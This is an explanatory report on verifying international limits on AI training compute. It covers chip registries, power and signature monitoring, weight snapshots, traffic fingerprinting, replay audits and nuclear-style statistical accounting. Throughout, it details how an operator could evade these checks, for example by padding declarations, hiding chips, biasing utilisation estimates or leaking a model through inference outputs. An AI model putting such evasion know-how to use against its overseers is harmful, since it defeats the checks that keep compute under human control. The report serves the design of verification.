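A registry that begins at the factory covers only new chips. According to an Epoch AI figure in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, leading designers had already sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. States would have to declare these older chips from their own records, and a state that meant to cheat would leave some out.

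Outsiders could check such a declaration only roughly. ChinaTalk estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The figure includes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, which wouldn't appear in a count of chips in China. The range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, about 380 times the size of the example theft. A state could omit tens of thousands of chips from its first declaration and still report a plausible total.

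Sales records help account for chips that crossed a border. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to confirm the location and owner of many existing chips. Nvidia and the large cloud companies know where most of their own equipment went. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because their buyers tried to avoid leaving records. At Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 could do more than 80 runs of 10^26 operations each in a year.

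If yearly sales of computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year and the registry records every new chip, the chips sold before it started would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. That growth might not last, particularly if the agreement itself limits production. Unregistered old chips would also remain useful as their share shrank. If 1% of the present 20 million H100-equivalents escaped the registry, those 200,000 could still do 25 runs of 10^26 operations a year until they wore out.

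The first declaration therefore deserves more effort than any later one. Whistleblowing and staff interviews may matter most at this stage. They need no new technology, and people who installed the chips may remember some that are missing from the declaration.

### Hours that no count can show

Even if all of these tools existed and worked, they could miss a secret run of 10^26 operations that used 7.9% of the example site's hours in a year. Inspectors would scan 100,000 labels and find 100,000 chips. The 28 chips they tested would all sign correctly and compute at full speed. The seals would be intact, the cameras would have recorded no server leaving, and the factories' records would agree with the registry. Inspectors would find no sign of a second site from satellites or suppliers.

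Inspectors could accurately check every chip every day and still have no chance of detecting the run, because *m*, the number of missing chips, is zero. Logs on the chips could reveal the run, but reading them checks how the chips were used rather than whether they are present.

The chip count determines how much chip-time the operator has to account for. For 100,000 verified chips, that is 36.5 million chip-days a year.

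## Accounting for the hours of declared chips

The operator's records are the obvious place to start accounting for the example site's 36.5 million chip-days a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit that uses cloud companies' allocation logs and bills. Each provider would calculate how many FLOP each customer's jobs used and check the total against the chip-hours it billed. They would also have to share information to catch customers who split their work between providers.

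*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable today. They help when the provider is honest but the customer may not be. Operators write their own logs, so a Verifier who suspects an operator of cheating needs evidence from another source.

### Why a busy chip is hard to measure

Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a chip is active. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on each server's power supply and protecting them with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Working out how much the chip computed while active is much harder. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. An H100 that is active all day might therefore perform less than 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP or as many as 7.8 × 10^19, about 90 times as many.

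Engineers also measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts each operation required by a job once. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all operations the chip performs, including repeats. Repeats are common in training, where the chips run data forward through the model and then work backward to calculate how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and recomputing them is often faster than keeping them in memory and fetching them.

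Suppose a chip does 50 operations in the time it could do 100 at peak, and 10 of the 50 are repeats. Its HFU is 50%, its MFU is 40%, and the ratio of HFU to MFU is 1.25. Inference normally has no repeats, so the ratio is 1. The 40% assumed for the example site is an MFU.

### Three ways to balance the account

In compute accounting, the Verifier estimates how much compute a site used and checks that declared work explains nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues describe three methods, all of which need separate checks that the operator did the declared work.

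| Method | Total use of the site | Use explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Count active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU) |
| Infer operations from power | Estimate hardware operations from power and other measurements | Declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
| Match physical signatures | Count active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose measurements match a declared job |

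**Efficient work.** Suppose the meters at the example site show 7.4 million active chip-days in a quarter, out of 9 million, and the operator declares jobs totaling 2.56 × 10^26 FLOP. If the Verifier assumes an MFU of 40%, one chip-day does 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP, and the declared jobs account for all 7.4 million active chip-days. If the Verifier assumes 50%, the same jobs account for only 5.9 million, and 1.5 million are unaccounted for.

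If an honest operator's engineers reach only 40% of the chips' peak performance, a Verifier who assumes 50% would look for 1.5 million chip-days of secret work that never happened. If a cheating operator's engineers reach 50%, it can finish the declared jobs in 5.9 million chip-days and spend the other 1.5 million on a secret run, and a Verifier who assumes 40% would find nothing wrong. The secret run would get 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter and pass 10^26 FLOP in the next quarter.

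Meters can't distinguish these cases, because they record 7.4 million active chip-days in both. Baker and colleagues would have the Verifier assume a high MFU, close to the best that anyone achieves on similar jobs and clusters. This makes cheating harder but puts honest, less efficient operators under suspicion. They suggest giving those operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. This would transfer technology to a rival, but they note that the possible gain is limited because developers already commonly reach about 50% MFU in training and nobody can exceed 100%.

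A cheating operator can still benefit from a trick that nobody else knows. If the Verifier assumes 50% and the operator secretly reaches 60%, the operator can hide about 1 million chip-days a quarter.

**Power.** The Verifier can instead measure the electricity the chips draw and convert it into operations:

hardware operations = ∫ power × operations per joule, over time

For instance, if a chip draws 500 watts and does 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, it does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40% of an H100's peak. But the number of operations per joule varies with the kind of arithmetic, how often the chip uses its memory, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Some operators also have good reasons to run chips inefficiently, such as answering users faster.

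The Verifier then has to compare hardware operations with declared model operations, so it must account for the ratio of HFU to MFU. At the example site, an honest operator with a ratio of 1.25 would do 3.2 × 10^26 hardware operations to complete its 2.56 × 10^26 declared ones. If the Verifier allows no repeats, 6.4 × 10^25 operations look suspicious. If it allows a ratio of 1.25, an operator that avoids repeats can hide that many undeclared operations. The agreement could cap the ratio, but a ban on repeats would make training substantially less efficient, so the method suits inference better.

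Even an accurate power reading can fit more than one job. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of each, as if each server had done the job it is worse at. In fact each did the job it is better at, so half the work is secret. The remedy is to reject declarations that imply such plainly inefficient use of the hardware.

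A few standard power meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment, which the Verifier has to subtract. Measuring each chip precisely may require a new server design, with a part between every chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Jobs leave patterns in a chip's power draw or data traffic over time. In the signature method, the Verifier predicts the pattern each declared job should produce and counts the chip-hours that match. It can get this prediction by running the job on similar hardware under its own control or by calculating the pattern from a model of the job. This avoids estimating utilisation for every job, but a cheat might fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern. Baker and colleagues recommended research on whether that is possible.

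### What signature tests have shown

Signature methods have had more testing than the other two. Ansari cites classifiers that used data such as power draw and memory traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. These classifiers worked when operators cooperated, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

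*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trains a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records of readings from the chips' own sensors, over 100 hours in all, and considers operators who try to deceive it. A suspect operator can forge or replay software readings because it controls the machine that reports them. A probe around the power cable avoids this problem.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers put such a probe on a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the detector on each disguise after hardening it against the other three. It caught at least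 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but less under the fourth.

A classifier of this kind identifies the type of work, so it can catch training on chips that should be doing inference, but it can't distinguish a declared training run from a secret one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead uses a monitor that compares the chip's current with a recording of the declared work and raises an alarm when they differ, so it needs no examples of forbidden jobs. In the test, the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

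One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the rate matters at the scale of the example site. If each of its 100,000 chips had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could only follow up patterns that persisted or appeared on many chips at once.

The recording is another weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But when the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could treat later hidden training as normal and raise no alarm. The Verifier therefore has to supervise the recording or make its own.

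Measuring the power of a whole building needs far less equipment. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so the site's power rises and falls with each round. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data-centre power. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs against a background of declared inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a meter that took at least two readings a second.

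They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and only one worked. The operator varied the work in each round by extreme amounts, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, training disguised this way took 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality. If that increase held for large models, a run of 10^26 operations at the example site would take 5.6 to 10.6 million chip-days instead of 2.9 million, or 15–29% of the site's chip-days for the year.

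The detection figures come from simulations, so the next step would be a test at a real data centre. The penalty and the background there may differ from those in the simulations, particularly if the site has many customers with irregular jobs.

### Snapshots of model weights

Power readings can show that a chip was training a model, but not which model. Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save evidence of the model itself. A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion, whose values change with every training step. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would briefly stop the chip at random moments and copy that portion to storage. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

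The operator keeps the copy of the weights, and the chip records only its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. An inspector who later reads the hash can ask the operator for the matching weights. The operator must also supply a transcript of the training that produced them, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, in a form that keeps these secret from the inspector. Inventing a false transcript that leads to exactly the same weights is probably very hard. If the transcript is true, it shows how large the training run was and what it used.

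Shavit gives an equation for the number of chips *s* that inspectors need to sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

The symbols mean:

- *p*: the detection probability that the Verifier wants
- *H*: the limit on a training run, in FLOP, and also the amount that a cheat computes beyond it
- *a*: the FLOP that one chip can do in a day at full speed
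- *T*: the number of days over which the cheat does the extra *H*
- *C*: the number of chips the Prover owns
- *f*: the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day
- *T_m*: the length of a monitoring period, in days

The cheat has to use a fraction H ÷ (a × T × C) of the chips. Each of these chips has a probability 1 − e^(−f × T_m) of having saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. The product of the two is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence.

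At the example site, *C* is 100,000 and *a* is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the violator spreads an extra 10^26 FLOP over a year. At full utilisation, this takes about 3,170 chips, or 3.2% of the site. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used for the run will have saved one in a 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.0% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors need to check about 75 chips a year, or six or seven every 30 days, for a 90% chance of catching the run.

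At 40% utilisation, the cheat needs 7,900 chips and inspectors need to check about 29. The number inspectors must check also depends on how often chips save snapshots. If chips saved one every hundred days, inspectors would need to check about 280 chips a year instead of 75.

The calculation assumes that the cheat gives certain chips entirely to the secret run. If it instead takes 3.2% of every chip's hours, the total number of incriminating snapshots is the same, but they are spread over more chips. A random chip then has about a 9% probability of holding evidence from the past 30 days, and checking 24 chips a year is enough. A secret run at a seized site is even easier to detect. At full speed, all 100,000 chips would do the extra 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days, and about 69% of them would have saved a snapshot of the secret model. Checking six random chips would reveal it with near certainty,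 though possibly only after the run had finished.

Snapshots are therefore well suited to detecting chip-time diversion, provided the chips actually save them. The operator could try to run firmware that doesn't save snapshots, so the chip would have to accept only firmware the manufacturer has signed and refuse to return to older versions. A manufacturer working with the Prover could still sign firmware with a hidden way to switch off the snapshots.

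Shavit also found no easy way for the firmware to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He expected owners would at first have to exempt some chips. At the example site, an exemption for 10% of the chips would leave 10,000 unmonitored, more than the 7,900 needed for the run. The later power tests might help, since they separated AI work from other work fairly well.

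No chipmaker appears to have released firmware that takes these snapshots. In 2026 Ansari still ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. Researchers have made more progress on checking that a claimed computation produces the recorded result, which is the other half of the scheme, and on recording evidence outside the chip.

### Recording what enters and leaves a site

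An operator gains little from a secret model if it can't get the model or its answers out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the Verifier, while the operator kept the original data. The Verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to show, inside a secure facility, that the matching data came from declared work.

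Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the operator receives exactly what the Verifier receives and can confirm that only hashes have left the site. The device also rewrites unused fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because a cheat could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing.

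The design had not been built by April 2026. The team had simulated part of the traffic processing in software, but at far below the speed of a data centre link. They noted that other researchers had built similar filters for fast links. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the engineers.

The largest remaining gap is in the answers that AI models give to users. Inference usually involves small random differences, and an operator can choose among them to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could escape this way even when the Verifier checks the output. A site with 200,000 busy chips could leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days, and the example site, with half as many chips, in under five. These figures assume the worst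 case, in which the whole site does inference and the operator controls all the output. Still, the device can't block the theft of a finished model until inference becomes repeatable.

An operator might also keep the model inside the building, use it for secret research, and send out only short results. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no filter can stop every bit from leaving, and say the defence is to check how the chips spend their time.

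*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, extends the idea. The operator would write a manifest listing which declared job each stretch of traffic belongs to. Secure computers inside the site would then check a random sample by rerunning the jobs. For inference, the recorded boundary could be as small as a group of a few hundred chips. Training would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or recorders on the much faster links between chips, and such recorders are more expensive and less tested.

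Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used or the split between training and inference, are not enough to stop a state that cheats in secret. His examples include rules about which models may run and what people may use them for, and totals reveal little about whether a state follows them. A plain limit on compute is easier to verify, because a reliable total would show a breach. The manifest covers work whose traffic crossed the boundary, while compute accounting covers hours that produced no such traffic. Cankaya lists resource accounting among the supporting mechanisms but says the work on it is still unpublished.

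He wants the whole system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the complete system to test whether these targets are realistic.

### Running declared work again

Both snapshots and traffic records depend on a test of whether a declared job produced its declared result. Repeating a whole training run would double the compute used, so the Verifier would pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model partway through training. For each pair, it would repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one. For inference, it would repeat a random sample of user requests.

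Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP has 1,000 such segments, and 7.9% of them are false. As with the 7,900 missing chips, 28 random checks give a 90% chance of catching at least one. Repeating 28 segments would occupy about 900 chips for 90 days. If the operator saved ten times as many checkpoints, the segments would be shorter and repeating 28 of them would occupy about 90 chips for the same time. Likewise, Cankaya notes that for inference, checking a single pass through the model takes less compute than checking a whole conversation. If 300 random checks find no fault, the Verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, however many records there are.

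The same job can give different numbers each time it runs, which complicates the comparison. Computers round each result, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, attributes much of the variation to the number of requests a server handles together, which changes with demand and affects the order of additions. Engineers can remove much of this variation with specialized software, as long as the model, the program and the hardware stay the same. The Verifier can then repeat the job once and require an exact match. Many companies use several kinds of chip and their own software, so a check on them has to allow for some differences.

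Exact matching is becoming more practical. According to Cankaya, the operator needs to record the chip model, the weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests handled together, and only the last changes from moment to moment. He reports exact replay of a small open model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for repeatable inference with its V4 model, and Cankaya and colleagues say it supposedly has little effect on speed.

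The Verifier also needs somewhere to do this work without learning the operator's secrets. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters inside the site, one trusted by the Prover, one trusted by the Verifier and one from a third party, which release a result only if all agree. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, might one day replace these clusters, but they are still slow. In one demonstration, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 300 proofs would take 67 hours on one chip, and frontier models are much larger.

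Replay requires storing user requests, which may contain medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the objection is mainly about privacy. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days if no problem turns up. Cankaya would let the Verifier recheck old records when better software is available. This deters cheating but requires the operator to keep the records much longer.

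Random replay tests the work an operator declares. It can't find a job the operator left out, because that job has no entry to pick. Replay therefore has to be combined with a count of the site's chip-hours.

### Meters inside the chips

A meter built into the chip would avoid many of these estimates. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that could report how much they computed and for how many hours, without revealing the model. Ansari compares three designs:

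- **Many small meters.** Up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip each keep a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. There is no single part for an attacker to disable, but all the blocks are exposed on the chip's surface.
- **One guarded processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all the instructions and data that go in and out. Engineers can protect one case more easily, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the whole meter, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
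- **Existing counters.** H100s already count operations, memory use and data traffic. This is the cheapest option, but the counters exist to help engineers find faults, and an operator can reach them through the firmware.

Ansari recommends the existing counters for domestic rules, where providers mostly cooperate, and the guarded processor for agreements between states. No working prototype of a governance meter existed when he wrote. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would then finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara and colleagues add that the meters must withstand attacks by states and must not leak the owner's secrets.

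An accurate meter would replace the estimate from power with a direct count of hardware operations. The Verifier would still have to decide how many repeated operations to allow for, and would need to know which declared job each operation belonged to.

### False and padded declarations

An operator can also make the account balance by exaggerating its declared work. Suppose it really does 2.13 × 10^26 FLOP of declared work in the quarter and reports 20% more, or 2.56 × 10^26. At 40% utilisation, the declaration explains all 7.4 million active chip-days, though the operator spent 1.2 million of them on something else. Baker and colleagues describe several such tricks and propose a remedy for each:

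| What the operator does | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Reports the same work more often than it did it | Search for near-duplicates and require them to be rare |
| Includes steps in the code that the chips never ran | Have a compiler and an AI model look for useless steps, and check whether the model is as good as the declared compute implies |
| Reports work by a large model when a cheaper method could predict the answers | Require intermediate results to match as well as the answers |
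| Claims too many repeated operations | Limit the ratio of HFU to MFU |
| Joins records of different training runs and presents them as one | Run cheap tests on every segment, because random samples would probably miss the few joins |
| Submits training code that copies in finished weights | Require the code to have the normal structure of training, and check each part separately |

The remedies for useless steps seem the weakest. The Verifier has to decide whether a computation contributes to the result, and developers constantly try new methods whose value isn't obvious. Baker and colleagues consider useless steps the hardest exaggeration to detect.

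Researchers have tested some defences against false training records. One is to make the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, so that the operator can't choose them to produce a particular result. Another is to check that the model has memorized its most recent training data. Baker and colleagues describe the experiments as limited and accept that a cheat might invent a new trick. They suggest saving the programs securely so that inspectors can re-examine them with better tools.

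Jobs unrelated to AI need their own checks. If the example site sells time for weather simulations, the Verifier can repeat parts of a simulation, as it does for training, or the operator can move such work to other kinds of chips. Otherwise the operator could label any hours it does not want to explain as non-AI work.

Staff can also expose false declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the declared jobs against what they know, on a computer that both sides supervise. The Verifier sees no code, and the operator can't see what the employee looks at. An engineer whose project had used 5% of the site's compute might notice that it was missing from the declaration. But the operator can give the secret work to a small, loyal group, and nobody knows how often such staff would speak up.

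### When chips are missing

An account of hours can still balance if the operator has removed 5,000 chips and reports them as switched off. Their 450,000 chip-days over the quarter, 5% of the site's total, are listed as idle. The operator does all its declared work on the other 95,000 chips, so the active hours match and every job passes when the Verifier repeats it. The building's power draw also matches what its active chips need. The traffic recorders cover this building's cables, so they would not record traffic from chips moved to another building.

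A current probe on each chip might help, because an idle chip usually still draws some current and an absent one draws none. But the operator could explain a zero reading by claiming that the power was off. Shavit's method would work better because its inspectors, like those who count chips, ask for particular serial numbers. With 75 checks a year, the chance of asking for at least one of the 5,000 missing chips is about 98%. Inspectors would then discover the theft, but they couldn't learn what the missing chip computed, because its snapshots are still on it or in storage that the operator controls.

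Even that check can't find chips that never entered the registry, and Cankaya and colleagues leave them outside the scope of their design. A state running such chips in a hidden building could let inspectors meter, sample and replay everything at its declared site, and all the results would match its reports.

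## How measurement error can hide a slow skim

Suppose that every chip in a state is registered and in its rack, and the only violation is the secret run that takes 7.9% of the example site's hours for a year. To find it, inspectors need an account of chip-time, which they can write like a nuclear material balance:

available chip-days − verified work − idle time − maintenance = unexplained chip-days

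The unexplained chip-days are the counterpart of material unaccounted for (MUF). In an average month, the site's 100,000 chips supply 3.04 million chip-days. Suppose 2,000 chips are under repair all month, which takes up 60,000 chip-days, and the meters record another 480,000 as idle. The other 2.5 million are active. The secret run uses 241,000 of them and the declared jobs need the remaining 2.26 million, so a perfect account would leave 241,000 unexplained.

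A plutonium plant has to measure its stock at the start and end of each period, but a data centre has no stock of chip-hours to measure because unused hours can't be saved. A verified chip count determines how many hours are available. Most of the error therefore comes from measuring verified work, because the Verifier has to use an estimate of utilisation to convert declared operations into chip-days.

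An operator could also list the secret hours as idle time or repairs. The IAEA calls unchecked entries of this kind "MUF tuners" because an operator can use them to set the MUF to any value it wants. Unless inspectors check these entries, the balance can't show that no hours were diverted.

### One month against twelve

Nobody has published a measurement of how accurate such an account would be at a real data centre. This example uses a standard error of 3% of the available hours, or about 91,000 chip-days a month. The IAEA expects 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 4% at a separate store for scrap, so 3% is within the range of nuclear experience, but it may still be optimistic. If the site's engineers reach 40% utilisation and the Verifier assumes 41.5%, about 90,000 chip-days of honest work will look unexplained.

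The skim of 241,000 chip-days is 2.6 times the standard error. This ratio is the signal. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm when the unexplained hours exceed 150,000 chip-days, a level that an honest operator would pass in 5% of months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of catching the skim is:

detection probability = Φ(signal − 1.645)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.645 is the value that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. For a signal of 2.6, the detection probability is 84%.

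A year of data makes the skim easier to detect if each month's error is independent of the others. The skim grows twelvefold, to 2.9 million chip-days. The standard error grows only by a factor of the square root of 12, to about 316,000 chip-days, because the monthly errors partly cancel. The skim is then 9.2 times the standard error, and the inspectors are practically certain to catch the run.

If the same error recurs every month, the total error also grows twelvefold, to 1.1 million chip-days. After a year, the signal is 2.6 and the detection probability is 84%, the same as after one month.

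Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so averaging reduces it. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same, like a kitchen scale that always reads 3% heavy. If you weigh a bag of flour twelve times on that scale, the average will still be about 3% too high.

A wrong utilisation estimate is a bias of this sort. A site has the same chips, the same engineers and similar software from one month to the next, so if the Verifier's estimate was too low in January, it will probably be too low by about the same amount in February. A cheat can also create the bias on purpose by hiding how efficient its engineers are, and the account will balance every month.

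Nuclear accountants have worked through the same problem. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) models a reprocessing plant that treats 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year and balances its plutonium accounts every five working days. The standard deviation of one balance is 4 kg of plutonium. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the total over 60 balances would be about 31 kg. In the model it is 154 kg, because the staff never recalibrate their instruments, and a 1% bias in measuring the incoming plutonium adds 2.5 kg in the same direction every time. Without the biases, the total would be uncertain by only about 6 kg.

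Real errors are a mixture. Over *n* months, the relative error of the account is:

error = √(bias² + random error² ÷ n)

A monthly error of 3% could consist of a 2% bias and a random error of about 2.2%. Averaged over twelve months, the total error falls to 2.1% and then hardly improves, because it can't go below the bias. Recalibration helps if each new estimate has an independent error. If inspectors re-estimated the site's utilisation from scratch every quarter and met that condition, the 3% would shrink to 1.5% over the year.

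Bias also helps an operator that diverts hours slowly. Spreading the run over two years takes about 4% of the site's hours, which gives a signal of 1.3 and a detection probability of 37%. Carrying unexplained hours forward from one year to the next exposes this operator if the monthly errors are independent, but not if they all come from the same bias.

### The same run in a larger fleet

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days whether the state has one site or ten. For a state with a million chips across ten sites, that is 0.79% of the chip-hours available in a year. A 3% measurement error is ten times as large in chip-days with ten sites as with one, so the same skim is easier to hide.

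| | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year's hours | 7.9% | 0.79% |
| Signal after one month | 2.6 (84%) | 0.26 (8%) |
| Signal after a year, independent errors | 9.2 (almost 100%) | 0.92 (23%) |
| Signal after a year, same bias every month | 2.6 (84%) | 0.26 (8%) |

The percentages in brackets are detection probabilities at a 5% false-alarm rate. An 8% chance of detection is barely better than the 5% chance of an alarm at an honest site. A lower threshold has the same effect as a larger fleet, so a secret run of 10^25 operations at the 100,000-chip site also gives signals of 0.26 and 0.92.

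The million-chip case is more realistic for a major power than the smaller case, which fits a single large site or a country with few chips. But it still overstates the inspectors' chance of catching the run. At ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's supply, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the run takes 0.28% of the year's chip-hours, and inspectors would catch it 6% of the time if the bias recurs and 9% if the errors are independent. The United States presumably has more chips than China.

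These figures come from treating the whole fleet as one account with one error. If ten sites have different engineers and software, their biases may differ and partly cancel. With ten independent biases of 3%, the error for the whole fleet is 0.95%, and the chance of catching an evenly spread skim over the year rises from 8% to 21%. The biases are less likely to cancel if one company runs all ten sites, or if the Verifier uses the same flawed model of efficiency for each.

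Inspectors who count chips can make up for a larger fleet with more random checks. Inspectors who face a bias can't.

### What a false alarm costs

The 5% false-alarm rate is a choice, and it can produce many false alarms. If inspectors run a separate test every month at that rate and the errors are independent, an honest site has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error is instead a bias that persists from month to month, fewer honest sites raise false alarms, but an unlucky one may do so month after month because its engineers are less efficient than the Verifier thinks. Waiting for more data will not clear that site.

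The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm rate at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies that staff have to investigate. At 1%, the detection probabilities fall from 84%, 23% and 8% to 62%, 8% and 2%.

Inspectors also have to decide what an alarm means. Suppose they think beforehand that one state in ten is running a secret job of this size. After an alarm in the 84% case, the probability that the state is cheating rises to 65%, which is a good reason to investigate. In the 8% case it rises only to 16%. The other parties would be demanding access to secret work because of an alarm that is much more likely to be false than true, and a state that had cheated could point to earlier alarms that came to nothing.

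An investigation also burdens honest operators, who may have to show how their software works or let inspectors time more of their jobs to clear themselves. Avenhaus and colleagues wrote in 1985 that inspectors of nuclear material should follow up an alarm, for instance by checking the data for mistakes, before making a final statement. No generally accepted procedure for this existed then. A compute agreement would need such a procedure before its first alarm.

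### Running totals

Nuclear statisticians developed tests that use each new balance as it arrives, so that they could notice losses before the end of the year. The simplest test raises an alarm when the running total of the MUF, called CUMUF, passes a threshold. The threshold has to rise over time because the total becomes more uncertain.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, works slightly differently. Each period, inspectors add the new unexplained amount to the old score and subtract a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero:

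new score = max(0, old score + unexplained amount − allowance)

At the example site, suppose the allowance is 120,000 chip-days, half of the monthly skim, and the alarm level is 200,000. If the account shows 300,000 unexplained chip-days in January, the score is 180,000. Another 150,000 in February, less the allowance, bring it to 210,000, and the inspectors raise an alarm. Either month alone could be chance, but the two together are harder to attribute to it. Without the reset, a run of months with negative balances would build up credit that an operator could later use to hide a skim.

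More elaborate tests subtract from each balance the error predicted from earlier ones. If the last ten balances were all about 3 kg too high, the predicted error for the eleventh is also about 3 kg, and the test uses only what remains after subtracting it. This removes much of a constant bias and makes sudden changes easier to see.

Avenhaus and colleagues simulated these tests on their model plant, with a total loss of 50 kg and a false-alarm rate of 5% over all 60 balances. Three of their loss patterns show how much the timing matters:

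| How the plant loses 50 kg | Running total | CUSUM | CUSUM on adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-constant loss over all 60 periods | 8.5% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Equal amounts in periods 11 to 50 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 95.7% |
| Two blocks of six periods each | 9.4% | 9.4% | 99.9% |

The adjusted test is excellent at finding a loss that starts or stops during the accounting period, but it can't find one that was there from the first day. It estimates the plant's normal level from the early balances, so a constant loss is counted as part of that level. In the same way, a power monitor can miss hidden training that was already running when the chip's normal current was recorded.

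Suppose the account of the million-chip fleet's compute has a constant 3% bias but varies by only 0.3% from month to month. If the state starts the secret run in July and finishes it in December, the unexplained share jumps by 1.6 percentage points, more than five times the monthly variation. An adjusted test would probably detect that jump, but a state that starts skimming before the first account and never stops would cause no jump.

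Stopping the skim can also expose it. When the simulated loss began in period 1 and ended in period 40, the adjusted tests did not detect it while it lasted but were very likely to detect it afterwards, once the balances shifted. An inspector who sees unexplained chip-hours suddenly fall should therefore ask why, although the operator may have finished its model by then.

A jump isn't proof either, because an honest operator's utilisation also changes when it switches from inference to training or installs new software. Data centres probably change their work more often than reprocessing plants do, so the adjusted tests would be less reliable in data centres than in the plant model.

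### Shorter balances and the year's total

Twelve monthly accounts don't guarantee a better chance of catching a slow skim than one annual account. Avenhaus and Jaech studied this question in 1981 in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, and Avenhaus and colleagues set out the result. It assumes that the total loss and the false-alarm rate are fixed for the whole period, and that the diverter knows which test the inspector will use and spreads the loss in whatever way is hardest to detect. The inspector then gets the highest guaranteed chance of detection by adding up all the balances and testing the total, ignoring the inventories in between.

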